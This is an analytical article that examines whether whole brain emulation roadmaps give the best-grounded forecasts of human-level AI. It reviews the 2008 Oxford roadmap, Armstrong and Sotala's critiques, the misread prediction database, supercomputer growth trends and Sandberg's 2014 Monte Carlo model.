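# The claim that whole brain emulation roadmaps give the best-grounded AI timelines

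## The 2008 roadmap and what Armstrong and Sotala said about it

Since the 1950s, computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have predicted when human-level AI will arrive, meaning a machine, built by any method, with mental abilities comparable to a person's. Their predictions often disagree by decades. A popular claim holds that the best-grounded timelines come from roadmaps for whole brain emulation, the project of copying a particular brain into software, because these rest on a causal model of how the technology would come about, while most other forecasts rest on an expert's hunch. The claim goes back to Armstrong and Sotala's paper *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), but it is stronger than anything they wrote there. The paper contains a few approving remarks about emulation but no ranking of timelines. The ranking comes from Armstrong's 2012 talk of the same title, and he used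 it to argue that everyone should be much less sure of their dates.

### What counts as an emulation

The roadmap Armstrong and Sotala had in mind is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a long technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University. Whole brain emulation means scanning the structure of one brain in detail and using the scan to build a software model that, on suitable hardware, behaves essentially as that brain would.

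An emulation reproduces a system's outward results, as a simulation does, but also reproduces the internal causes of those results at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom formally describe a system as having a state x(t) that changes by a rule f under an input I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

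A strict reading of the definition would exclude brains. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies with very slightly different starting states will drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, which is that the model's errors should be smaller than the noise a living brain already tolerates. The copy would then do something the original might have done, though not necessarily exactly what it did.

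The 2008 roadmap ranks several levels of success. The lowest are collections of data: a parts list, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two. Next comes a model that shows generic brain activity, such as sleeping and waking states, then one with the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species, then one with most of the memories and skills of a particular individual. The highest level includes an emulation that could do all the tasks of a job normally done by a human. It also includes questions of consciousness and personal identity, which the roadmap sets aside.

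A model that reached the species-typical level for humans would learn and behave as people do, which is enough to meet the definition of human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala likewise define AI by "human-comparable cognitive performance", which covers both machines that engineers designed and machines they copied from a brain.

### The Oxford roadmap

The roadmap grew out of a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. The participants worked in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology. Sandberg and Bostrom combined a white paper circulated among the participants with their additions to it. The two also adopted a rule from Nick Szabo, a writer on speculative technology, that anyone designing a technology that does not yet exist should name its untested assumptions and the experiments that would test them.

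They divide the work into three capabilities:

- **Scanning** covers preserving a brain, cutting it into manageable pieces and imaging them finely enough to record whatever matters to its function.
- **Translation** turns the images into a model that runs. Software has to trace the cells, find the synapses, identify the cell types and estimate how each part behaves, and a mathematical model of neural activity then has to use those values.
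- **Simulation** needs a computer with enough memory, processing power and internal bandwidth to run the result, plus a simulated body and some surroundings for it to act in.

Translation is easy to underrate because a scan can look like the whole job. A scan that captured only the wiring would yield a connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections. Biologists published such a map for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. But in 2008, as Sandberg and Bostrom point out, they still lacked detailed measurements of how those neurons behave electrically.

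The milestones fall into two phases. In the first, researchers find out how much biological detail a model needs (the roadmap distinguishes eleven levels) and show that they can work out what a cell or synapse does from its image. The second phase begins with an automated pipeline that takes in a tissue sample and produces a running model without much human help. Researchers then scale up from the worm to an insect or snail that can learn, then to a mouse or rat, a larger mammal and finally a human. Some of these steps include a test. For instance, researchers could train a snail before scanning it and check whether the emulation gives the trained response. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to at least attempting to emulate an invertebrate.

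The whole scheme depends on scale separation, the assumption that below some level of detail simple rules can stand in for the brain's fine workings without changing its behaviour. Computers have this property. A programmer can emulate an old machine by reproducing what it does to its bits, and can ignore the exact currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack it: nobody can predict the large swirls without also computing the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that if brains turned out to be like turbulence, emulation would be infeasible, and they mention a finding that gives some pause, that stimulating a single neuron can influence a sensory decision. They list several further assumptions:

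- Brain activity is computable, or at least every part of it that affects behaviour is.
- Knowing the components and their interactions is enough, and nobody has to understand the brain as a whole.
- Scientists can understand the smallest components in the model well enough to simulate them accurately.
- A computer that people could actually build can run the model.
- The brain and some parts of the body suffice, without the entire body.

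The assumption about understanding matters most for forecasting, because if emulation needs no theory of intelligence, nobody has to wait for one. Sandberg and Bostrom write, however, that researchers will still need some understanding of brain function to know which data to collect and to tell whether a model works.

Sandberg and Bostrom asked readers to regard the roadmap "only as a first draft" and stressed how speculative much of it was. They defended publishing it anyway on the grounds that the stakes were very high, so weak methods were better than none. They thought emulation was better placed than AI in one respect, because it had a well-defined goal that extrapolations of existing technology might reach, whereas for AI they saw no "clear metric of how far we are from success". They treated the two as separate technologies throughout and said that AI might overtake emulation.

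### What the papers contain

Armstrong and Sotala sort predictions about AI into four types: timelines, scenarios, plans, and general statements about the field. They use the roadmap as their example of a plan, which is a conditional prediction that a certain scheme will succeed if someone carries it out. A plan in this sense does not need a date. In their paper, they analyse 95 timeline predictions from a database and leave the other types to later work.

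Armstrong and Sotala complain that AI prediction has almost no empirical evidence to go on and conclude that any forecast in the field deserves less trust than one from the social sciences. They then call this "somewhat over-harsh", since a few methods come closer to science, such as the emulation model, which "makes testable predictions along the way". The roadmap's milestones support this, because if a well-funded attempt to emulate the worm kept failing, that would count against the roadmap decades before anyone scanned a human brain.

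In their other remark, they distinguish grind, which is progress that follows from enough work and money, from insight, which is progress that needs a new idea and is far harder to date. They argue that a forecast that assumes grind should be accepted only if the forecaster makes a good case that grind is enough to produce an AI. They call emulation forecasts "one of the few that make this case convincingly" and, in the same sentence, promise an analysis in a subsequent paper.

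So the strongest praise in the paper is a verdict whose supporting argument had yet to appear. Armstrong also worked at the same institute as Sandberg and Bostrom, who thank him in the roadmap for his comments, and he and Sotala thank both of them in turn. The verdict may still be right, but it adds little independent support to the roadmap.

The promised analysis does not seem to have appeared. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) repeat the sentence about grind almost word for word but leave out the promise. They still use the roadmap as their example of a plan, but their five case studies cover other predictions: the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave AI its name, Hubert Dreyfus's early attack on the field, John Searle's Chinese room argument, Ray Kurzweil's forecasts from 1999 and Steve Omohundro's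 paper on the drives that AI systems might develop. They conclude that people should see timeline predictions in general "as containing little useful information", and they make no exception there for emulation.

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014), by one of the roadmap's authors, is the nearest thing to the missing analysis. It describes a program that draws random values for the computing power, money, scanning and neuroscience that emulation would need, and records the date by which all of them are available. Sandberg thanks Armstrong and the economist Robin Hanson for encouraging the model and forcing him to finish writing it up. But the model cannot show that emulation is a matter of grind, because it assumes that researchers can solve the problem of interpreting scans. Sandberg doubts that anyone can estimate progress on such an open-ended problem, and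 he describes the inputs as "the author's own guesses".

### The talk, and the word "causal"

The stronger wording comes from the 2012 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, where Armstrong called forecasts of emulation "our current best timeline predictions." Among the reasons he briefly gave were that forecasters had broken the problem into parts and argued that it needed hard work but no new insights. He presented this assessment as one more reason for people to spread out their uncertainty, although the phrase quoted alone sounds like advice to adopt the emulation date.

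Sandberg had run an early set of simulations under three scenarios, and the probable dates for emulation covered the entire century. Armstrong considered this the best of a poor group of forecasts, and he reasoned that if it was uncertain by about a hundred years, most of the others should be at least as uncertain. Someone who predicted human-level AI for 2040, give or take a few years, would be claiming far more precision than the people with the most carefully worked-out model.

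When an audience member asked whether more uncertainty meant later dates, Armstrong answered that it meant both earlier and later ones, since someone might have a crucial insight the next day. His own 80 percent range, which he said he had not fully formalised, was 5 to 100 years, or 2017 to 2112 counted from 2012. The range covers human-level AI by any route, and its early end allows for routes that don't involve scanning brains.

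The talk accounts for "best" in the popular claim, but "causal" comes from Armstrong and Sotala's classification of predictions by method. A causal model derives an outcome from the factors that produce it, as a physicist does from momentum, energy and charge, so changing a factor changes the forecast. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining what drives it. Their example of a highly successful non-causal model is Moore's law, the long exponential growth in computing power. They refer to "the whole brain emulations model" but never call it causal.

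A reader could still defend the label, because the roadmap breaks emulation into the things it depends on, and a model with more biological detail would need more computing and so arrive later. But Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when those computing needs would be met by assuming that Moore's law "continues unchanged". In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, the roadmap therefore combines a causal account of what emulation requires with a non-causal forecast of when computers will be fast enough. For the parts specific to emulation, such as automatically identifying cells and synapses, Sandberg and Bostrom had no comparable trend to extend. They considered these parts the hardest to forecast, because few researchers worked on them and commercial demand was weak.

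Armstrong and Sotala also did not use "causal" as a term of praise. The only AI forecast they call causal is Kurzweil's, which derives the pace of computing from a supposed law governing both evolution and technology. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues judged that law "almost certainly in error". They tested it by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone a little differently. Moore's law, the non-causal model, did well on the same test.

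## Why a decomposed forecast was expected to beat expert hunches

The word "causal" adds little to the case for emulation forecasts, so the case rests on the reasons Armstrong gave in his 2012 talk. He said that emulation forecasters had broken the problem into parts, argued that it needs only grind, stated the assumptions behind their scenarios, could get some feedback as work progressed, and could point to several routes to the same goal. The 2012 paper contains the material for a fuller argument. Experts judge badly when they get no feedback and have not broken the problem down. Simple models often beat the experts who design them. People can forecast grind but not insight, so the most reliable dates should be those for a technology that needs only grind. Each of these claims has some evidence, but not enough to support the argument.

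### When experts judge well

The claim about experts comes from psychological research, in particular a 1992 paper by James Shanteau. This research suggests that the quality of an expert's judgement depends mainly on the kind of task. Armstrong and Sotala reproduce a table of ten task properties:

| Experts tend to judge well when | Experts tend to judge badly when |
|---|---|
| what they are judging stays the same | what they are judging changes |
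| the decision concerns things | the decision concerns behaviour |
| experts agree about what they are looking at | experts disagree about it |
| the problem is more predictable | the problem is less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats | the task is unique |
| feedback is available | feedback is unavailable |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
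| the problem breaks into parts | the problem does not break into parts |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Predicting the date of human-level AI mostly has the unfavourable properties in the table's right-hand column. When Armstrong and Sotala wrote, nobody had built such a machine, experts disagreed by decades, and most forecasters could expect no feedback. The only clearly favourable property they found was that people expect errors in this field and allow for them. They left some rows of the table undecided, such as whether a prediction about human-level AI concerns a thing or a behaviour.

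In the talk, Armstrong picked out three properties as especially important: whether experts agree, whether the problem breaks into parts and, "towering above all else", whether feedback is available. Forecasters can work on the second by splitting the question of when emulation will arrive into smaller ones, such as how fine a scan has to be, how much memory the model needs and how fast memory is getting cheaper. Other people can then check each answer. Armstrong and colleagues concluded in 2014 that the best predictions probably come from "well decomposed models".

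Feedback is harder to get, because someone forecasting emulation might see only a handful of milestones met or missed in a whole career, whereas a weather forecaster learns every day whether yesterday's forecast was right. The roadmap is therefore much better than a hunch at breaking up the problem, but only slightly better at providing feedback, which Armstrong considered the most important property.

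Breaking up the problem has also failed badly at least once. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference were as expert on AI as anyone at the time. They included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed one of IBM's first computers. Their proposal divided intelligence into parts, such as using language and forming abstractions, and sketched simple models for some of them. They thought ten people could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a summer. Armstrong and colleagues call the plan well decomposed and say it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available. But it was very wrong, and in 2014 they thought nobody had yet fully accomplished the tasks it named.

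They think the organisers understood a concept like language informally, captured a little of that understanding in a formal model, and assumed the rest would follow. A list of parts doesn't help much if one of them is far harder than its name suggests. Translation is the obvious candidate in the emulation roadmap.

### Formulas and judgement

Armstrong and Sotala also argue that where experts do badly, a simple model often does better, even if the experts designed it themselves by spelling out their criteria. They cite *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of studies predicting human health and behaviour. The studies compared predictions an expert made from data by judgement ("clinical") with those made by a formula or statistical rule ("mechanical").

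On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than the experts. Depending on how Grove and colleagues ran the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 percent. A large share of the studies showed no substantial difference. The formulas kept their advantage regardless of the task or the judges' experience. The experts did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview.

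This is good evidence about predictions of that kind. But the researchers could find out what happened to the people in question, so they could score both methods, and anyone designing a formula could test it on past cases. There are no past cases of human brain emulation, so a forecaster has to work out the formula by reasoning and guess some of the inputs. Grove and colleagues compared ways of combining data, so their result gives no reason to think a formula can make up for bad inputs.

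Part of the advantage probably does carry over, because people combine probabilities badly. Suppose a technology needs four things, each with an independent, even chance of being ready by 2050. The chance that all four will be ready is (1/2)⁴, or about 6 percent. Someone who thought about them one at a time could easily think 2050 was an even bet. An explicit model avoids this mistake. It can also account for the alternative routes Armstrong mentioned. If there are two independent ways to meet a requirement, each with an even chance of working, the chance of meeting it rises to 75 percent.

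However, the arithmetic accounts only for the listed requirements. If the forecaster left out a fifth with a one-in-ten chance of being ready by 2050, the true figure would be below 1 percent.

A more direct test would be to check whether decomposed forecasts beat hunches for technologies that people eventually built. An audience member at Armstrong's talk suggested a similar test, comparing AI predictions with predictions about problems in other fields that had since been solved. Armstrong called it a very good idea and said he hadn't done it, mainly because he had no convenient database. His preference for decomposed forecasts was therefore an extrapolation from research on other kinds of task.

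### Why emulation seemed to need only grind

Grind is predictable because people have done similar work before. Armstrong's example was the next Michael Bay blockbuster, since anyone can estimate how long it will take from earlier films and their usual delays. Armstrong and Sotala add video games, whose release dates are often too optimistic but rarely absurd. They treat Moore's law as the extreme case, in which the efforts of many engineers average out to a steady trend. They also note that managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take, except when they are directly involved in it. That could be a problem for emulation forecasts, since many people who know enough to make them presumably want emulation to be built.

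The most common kind of bad forecast, in their view, is "Moore's law hence AI". The forecaster picks some property of the brain, such as its number of synapses or operations per second, works out when computers will match it, and predicts human-level AI for that year. The hardware date might be quite accurate, but the computer would still need a program, and the forecaster allows no time for anyone to discover how to write it. Armstrong objected that these forecasters were predicting when someone would have a new insight, while pretending to predict the results of steady, routine work.

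Dividing AI into separate abilities does not remove the difficulty of forecasting it. When someone asked about predictions for narrower tasks, Armstrong replied that even if a forecaster correctly predicted when voice recognition, translation and so on would arrive, they would still have to show that somebody could combine them into a general AI.

Emulation has an answer to this. A brain's parts already fit together, so what remains is measuring and copying them, which looks like grind.

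Emulation is grind, though, only if measuring and copying need no important new ideas, which Armstrong and Sotala asserted but never defended at length. In a 2014 footnote, Armstrong and colleagues also conceded that grind and insight differ only in degree. Supporters can therefore claim at most that emulation needs less insight than other routes, not that it needs none, and this comparison is much harder to establish.

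### The Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, to illustrate how hard insight is to predict. They asked how anyone would estimate the time to a proof, and remarked that the problem's age suggested it was probably not close to being solved.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the result.

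Forecasters had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to take much longer. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, reports that the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035 only days earlier, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month before that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026. People more often accuse forecasters of expecting progress too soon. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, mentions the view that AI has repeatedly been over-hyped.

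Armstrong and Sotala were right that it is very hard to predict when an insight will come. One response to the proof was that the problem must have been easier than expected. Häggström considers this response an attempt to avoid the obvious conclusion about AI. Even if it is correct, it supports Armstrong and Sotala on this point, since nobody could tell how easy the problem was until it was solved.

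The proof fits less well with their assumption that work and money can't be relied on to produce insight. Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, describes a joint effort. Alpöge saw that two ideas might be combined, because they already worked together in a simpler setting, and he found the right place to try them on the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. Among many other things, it suggested how long a certain chain of constructions should be, an idea that Alpöge expected to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". His list of the advances that led to the proof begins on 6 October, with a result from OpenAI, and ends on 16 November. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises press reports that Alpöge had spent months guiding the model through repeated attempts.

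A mathematician's persistence and a lot of computing produced ideas that Armstrong and Sotala would have called insight. If this works in other fields, companies will be able to buy at least some insight much as they buy engineering.

The methods may not work equally well everywhere. A computer can check a proof, so an AI system can try one idea after another and discard the failures. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test". Checking whether a model neuron behaves like the original takes laboratory measurements, which are slower than checking a proof by computer.

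Still, the proof weakens the case for preferring emulation forecasts. They were supposed to be better because the other routes to human-level AI depended on new ideas, and nobody could predict when those would come. If AI systems can supply some of those ideas, the wait could be much shorter than it seemed in 2012. An emulation forecast that assumes only humans do the research would then also predict too late a date.

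### The database of predictions

Armstrong and Sotala's evidence against hunches was a database of 95 timeline predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster had given a range. Two predictions were often fifty years apart. Armstrong and colleagues later calculated a standard deviation of 26 years, excluding dates after 2100.

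Armstrong and Sotala labelled 62 of the predictions "expert" and 33 "non-expert". Of the expert predictions, 21 (34 percent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39 percent) of the non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts had no visible advantage over non-experts.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that that conclusion came from misreading a spreadsheet. The published data recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, with labels such as "causal model", "outside view", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority", but not who was an expert. The "expert authority" label seems to have covered both experts who relied on their own intuition without giving further reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. Exactly 62 predictions carried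 that label. The misreading had put the AI researcher Marcus Hutter among the non-experts, the journalist Brad Darrach among the experts, and Ray Kurzweil and several others in both groups.

Both authors agreed that Grace was right. Sotala suggested that the column had been misread in this way, and Armstrong sent her a new analysis that sorted the predictions by who had made them. It separates people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, from other AI researchers:

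| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look rather different, with AGI researchers the most optimistic and futurists not far behind. The researchers may know more, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it, and we can't tell which from these figures. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but thought that every group except "others" still tended to favour dates 10 to 25 years away.

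The correction also matters for the argument about models. Armstrong and Sotala had unintentionally compared predictions based on authority with all the others, including those based on models, and found almost no difference. This doesn't support the idea that models do better than hunches.

It is not much evidence against the idea either. Grace warns that the two groups are too muddled to show much. The 33 predictions mix models with philosophical arguments, restatements and unclear cases, and whether someone gave reasons may have been largely a matter of chance. Kurzweil, for example, gave similar dates whether or not he mentioned hardware trends. Two groups with similar dates could also differ in accuracy, but nobody could measure that for predictions that had not yet come due.

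Forecasters disagree widely no matter how they are sorted, so many of them must be wrong by decades. That is a good reason to distrust a hunch about when human-level AI will arrive, but the database cannot show that a model's forecast deserves more trust.

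## How scanning and computing estimates become a date

To estimate when emulation would be possible, Sandberg and Bostrom first chose an emulation level, or degree of biological detail, and estimated how much computing a human brain would need at that level. They then extended the past trend in computer performance to find the first year in which a project with a given budget could afford a large enough computer. That year is only the earliest date for the hardware, because it allows no time for scanning or translation. Sandberg added both in his 2014 model, which gives a probability for each date.

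### Choosing how much detail to copy

Across the roadmap's eleven levels, more detailed models need more computing but less theory. A coarse model needs little computing, but researchers must understand what a brain region does before replacing it with a simple module. Modeling individual molecules requires much less of that understanding but an enormous computer.

In an informal poll, participants at the 2007 workshop mostly favoured levels 4 to 6:

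- Level 4, a spiking neural network, includes every neuron and connection, the firing of each neuron and the changing state of each synapse.
- Level 5, electrophysiology, divides each neuron into small compartments and also tracks their voltages, currents and ion concentrations, and the channels that let ions through the cell membrane.
- Level 6, the metabolome, adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules in each compartment.

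Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, which track the states and positions of protein complexes. John Fiala, who proposed the original version of the scale, thought that level 4 was the coarsest level that could capture an individual brain and that a full account would probably need level 6 or finer.

The poll recorded opinions on a question that no experiment had settled. In an appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom collect other researchers' estimates of the brain's computing capacity. These range from 10¹² operations per second, scaled up from the retina, to 10²⁸, which assumes that protein tubes inside each neuron also compute. At the growth rates in the roadmap, computers would take 60 to 100 years to get from the lowest estimate to the highest.

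The level also determines how fine the scan has to be. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals, can be 50 nanometres across or less, and so can the narrow necks that attach many synapses to their cells. Images need a resolution of around 5 nanometres to show them clearly. The participants settled on 5×5×50 nanometres, with pixels 5 nanometres wide and slices 50 nanometres thick. Scanning one cubic millimetre of brain at that resolution produces 8×10¹⁴ measurements.

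A complete electron microscope map of a human brain, at a slightly finer resolution, would take up about a billion terabytes, while running the roadmap's level 5 model needs only 10,000. Researchers would therefore want to convert the images into traced cells as they went along, rather than store them all.

### From a brain to a year

The computing estimate is the number of quantities in the model times the operations needed to update each one times the number of updates per second. At level 6, the model has 10¹⁶ compartments with 100 chemicals in each, or 10¹⁸ quantities. Each update takes about 1,000 operations, and each quantity is updated 10,000 times a second, so the total is 10²⁵ operations per second.

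Sandberg and Bostrom compared these totals with two trends in processing power per dollar. It had grown tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary ("commodity") computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. Memory per dollar had grown tenfold every 4.8 years. These are some of the resulting dates for a machine costing $1 million:

| Level | Operations per second | Enough memory | Enough processing (commodity trend) | Enough processing (supercomputer trend) |
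|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5: electrophysiology | 10²² | 2019 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6: metabolome | 10²⁵ | 2029 | 2087 | 2044 |
| 8: protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2038 | 2100 | 2052 |
| 10: single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2069 | 2201 | 2111 |

A budget of $1 billion brings the commodity dates forward by 19 years and the supercomputer dates by 11. Because the trends are exponential, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing requirement moves the date by only about five years. The growth rate matters much more, and at level 5 the choice between the two trends changes the date by 35 years.

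The supercomputer column also seems to contain a mistake. Sandberg and Bostrom based their supercomputer prices on Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million and ran at about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2008. At that price, $1 million would have bought a hundredth of that speed, but their formula gives the printed dates only if $1 million bought the whole machine. Correcting this moves every date in the column about seven years later, to 2026 for level 4, 2041 for level 5 and 2052 for level 6.

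Their main conclusion was that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. The corrected supercomputer date is still consistent with this, as is the commodity date for a project with $1 billion.

### What happened to the hardware trend

Sandberg and Bostrom also forecast the speed of the 500th-fastest supercomputer in the world, on the reasoning that a major research project could probably get a machine of that rank. Their formula for its operations per second in year t is

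P(t) = 9×10¹² × 10^((t − 2008)/3.92)

(The printed version starts from 9×10⁶, evidently because it counts in millions.) One of their estimates for a human brain assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ compartments each, and 1,200 operations per second for each compartment to solve the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a standard description of how a neuron's membrane produces electrical signals. That comes to 1.2×10¹⁸ operations per second, and the date follows:

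t = 2008 + 3.92 × log₁₀(1.2×10¹⁸ / 9×10¹²) ≈ 2008 + 3.92 × 5.12 ≈ 2028

The computing requirement is probably too low. The level 5 row of the roadmap's table allows about 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond, not per second. If the 1,200 operations were also meant to cover a millisecond, the requirement rises to 1.2×10²¹ and the date moves to about 2040.

The growth rate has turned out to be a bigger problem. For 2026 the formula gives about 350 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). The journalist 翁 (2026) reports in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that the actual figure in the November 2026 edition of the TOP500, the twice-yearly list of the fastest supercomputers, is 2.857 petaflops. That is about 1/120 of the predicted speed, and the formula gives it for late 2017.

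In November 2020 the 500th machine ran at 1.32 petaflops, and TOP500 (2020) already described a "flattening performance growth curve". Since then its speed has grown at a rate of tenfold every 18 years. If that rate holds, the 500th machine will reach 1.2×10¹⁸ operations per second in about 2074, 46 years later than the roadmap's formula gives. Using the average rate since 2008 instead gives about 2046. At the recent rate, the machine would not reach the higher requirement of 1.2×10²¹ until after 2120.

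The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the start of the slowdown to 2008, the year of the roadmap, and attributes it mainly to the end of Dennard scaling, the tendency of transistors to use less power as they shrank. That tendency had let engineers make chips faster without making them hotter. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the growth of supercomputers might soon run into limits on energy, cooling and space, but they left the growth rate in their formula unchanged.

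A determined project could use a faster machine than the 500th, though. TOP500 (2026) lists LineShine, in Shenzhen, as the fastest at 2.198×10¹⁸ operations per second, which is enough for the lower estimate. The list also misses much new hardware, because companies are putting it into AI data centres. 翁 cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity equals more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the low precision AI uses, so together they exceed the 10²² in the level 5 row. However, this capacity is spread over many sites and owners, and a neuron model might need higher precision.

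So the total amount of computing in the world has not fallen behind the way the 500th machine has. But the dates in the roadmap's table depend on how much computing a dollar buys, and the supercomputer trend looks far too optimistic about that. It implies that a machine as fast as LineShine would cost about $3 million in 2026. The commodity trend implies about $1 billion, which is a more believable price for a national supercomputer. The table's commodity dates, which run from 2042 to 2087 for levels 4 to 6, are therefore the better ones to use today.

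### Sandberg's 2014 model

Sandberg's program repeats its random draws many times, which is what makes it a Monte Carlo model. The share of runs in which emulation arrives by a given year is the probability of emulation by that year. Each run uses these values:

| Quantity | How the program chooses it | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation level | around detailed electrophysiology, with a spread of about one level | opinions at the 2007 workshop |
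| Budget for computing | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely | a guess |
| Future computing per dollar | an S-shaped curve fitted to a random resample of past data | measurements of the past, and an assumption about the future |
| Start of serious research | some time in the next 30 years | a guess |
| Years to develop scanning | an average of about 10, with a standard deviation of 10 | a comparison with the mapping of the human genome |
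| Years to learn to interpret scans | a broad range, with a standard deviation of 30 | a guess |

The level of detail determines how much computing the emulation needs, and the budget and the trend in computing prices determine when a project can afford it. The estimates for scanning and interpretation both count time from the start of research. Emulation arrives when computing, scanning and interpretation are all ready.

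Suppose the program draws level 5, a budget of $100 million and a research start in 2030. Level 5 takes 10²² operations per second, so each dollar has to buy 10¹⁴ of them. In 2007 a dollar bought about 10⁶. If computing per dollar grows tenfold every 5.6 years, the middle estimate in the roadmap, the necessary eight steps take 45 years and the hardware is ready in 2052. Say scanning takes 12 years and interpretation 28. Then

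arrival = max(2052, 2030 + 12, 2030 + 28) = 2058

In this run a larger budget would make no difference, because neuroscience is the bottleneck. If the program had drawn level 6 and left everything else the same, the computer would have to be a thousand times faster. Hardware would then be the bottleneck, and the computer would be ready in about 2069.

Sandberg ran 100,000 such scenarios. He then repeated the exercise with older data on computer performance from the economist William Nordhaus, and again with a plain exponential curve in place of the S-shaped one:

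| Version | Median date, if emulation arrives | Middle half of the dates | Runs in which computers never become good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | 20% |
| Nordhaus's data | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | 51% |
| Exponential curve | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | none |

The chance of emulation before 2040 is 2.4 percent in the main version and 10 percent with Nordhaus's data. Hardware arrived last in 56 percent of the main runs, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. With Nordhaus's data, neuroscience arrived last in 51 percent of runs, hardware in 32 percent and scanning in 17 percent.

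Whether hardware or neuroscience is ready last affects how much warning people would get. If hardware is last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals while waiting for more powerful computers. If neuroscience is last, emulation could arrive suddenly after decades of little apparent progress, and computers might by then be powerful enough to run many copies at once.

The medians leave out the runs that fail. If those are included, the main version does not reach even odds of emulation until some time between 2064 and 2080. The version using Nordhaus's data has the earliest median, but it never reaches even odds because more than half of its runs fail.

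The exponential curve gives the latest dates even though it never levels off. A single exponential has to fit the whole history of computing, so it rises more slowly in the decades that matter, although it eventually passes any requirement. The S-shaped curves can follow the faster growth in computing after 2000 before they flatten. Sandberg thought the alternative data and curves did not change his conclusions drastically, but the half-century difference, which is mainly due to the shape of one curve, is drastic for someone who wants a date.

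The S-shaped curves also have little basis in physics. Sandberg chose them because physical limits must eventually slow computing down, but he fitted them only to past performance. The middle 90 percent of his scenarios for 2100 range from about 10¹⁵ to more than 10⁵² instructions per second per dollar. He notes in a footnote that a kilogram of matter, using single atoms as bits, could perform up to about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. He also warns against treating the 20 percent failure rate as a serious estimate of whether emulation is possible.

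### Measurements and guesses

Past computer performance is the only input to the 2014 model that people have measured at all thoroughly. Biologists can roughly count neurons and synapses, but how much detail to model inside them is still a matter of opinion. The scanning time comes from one analogy. The research start and the interpretation time are guesses, and together they guarantee many of the results, because work that begins by 2044 and usually takes a few decades will mostly finish this century.

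The model also leaves out the costs of scanning and electricity, even though some of its emulations would use more electricity than the whole world generates. These omissions make the dates too early. The requirement that an emulation run at the speed of a living brain has the opposite effect, because a slower emulation could be built sooner.

Sandberg defends the model by saying it is transparent, so people can explore different assumptions and update it as they learn more. The hardware forecasts support him, since anyone can compare the roadmap's formula with the TOP500 and put in a slower growth rate without changing the estimates of the brain. Readers can also see the apparent mistakes over Roadrunner's price and milliseconds only because the arithmetic was published.

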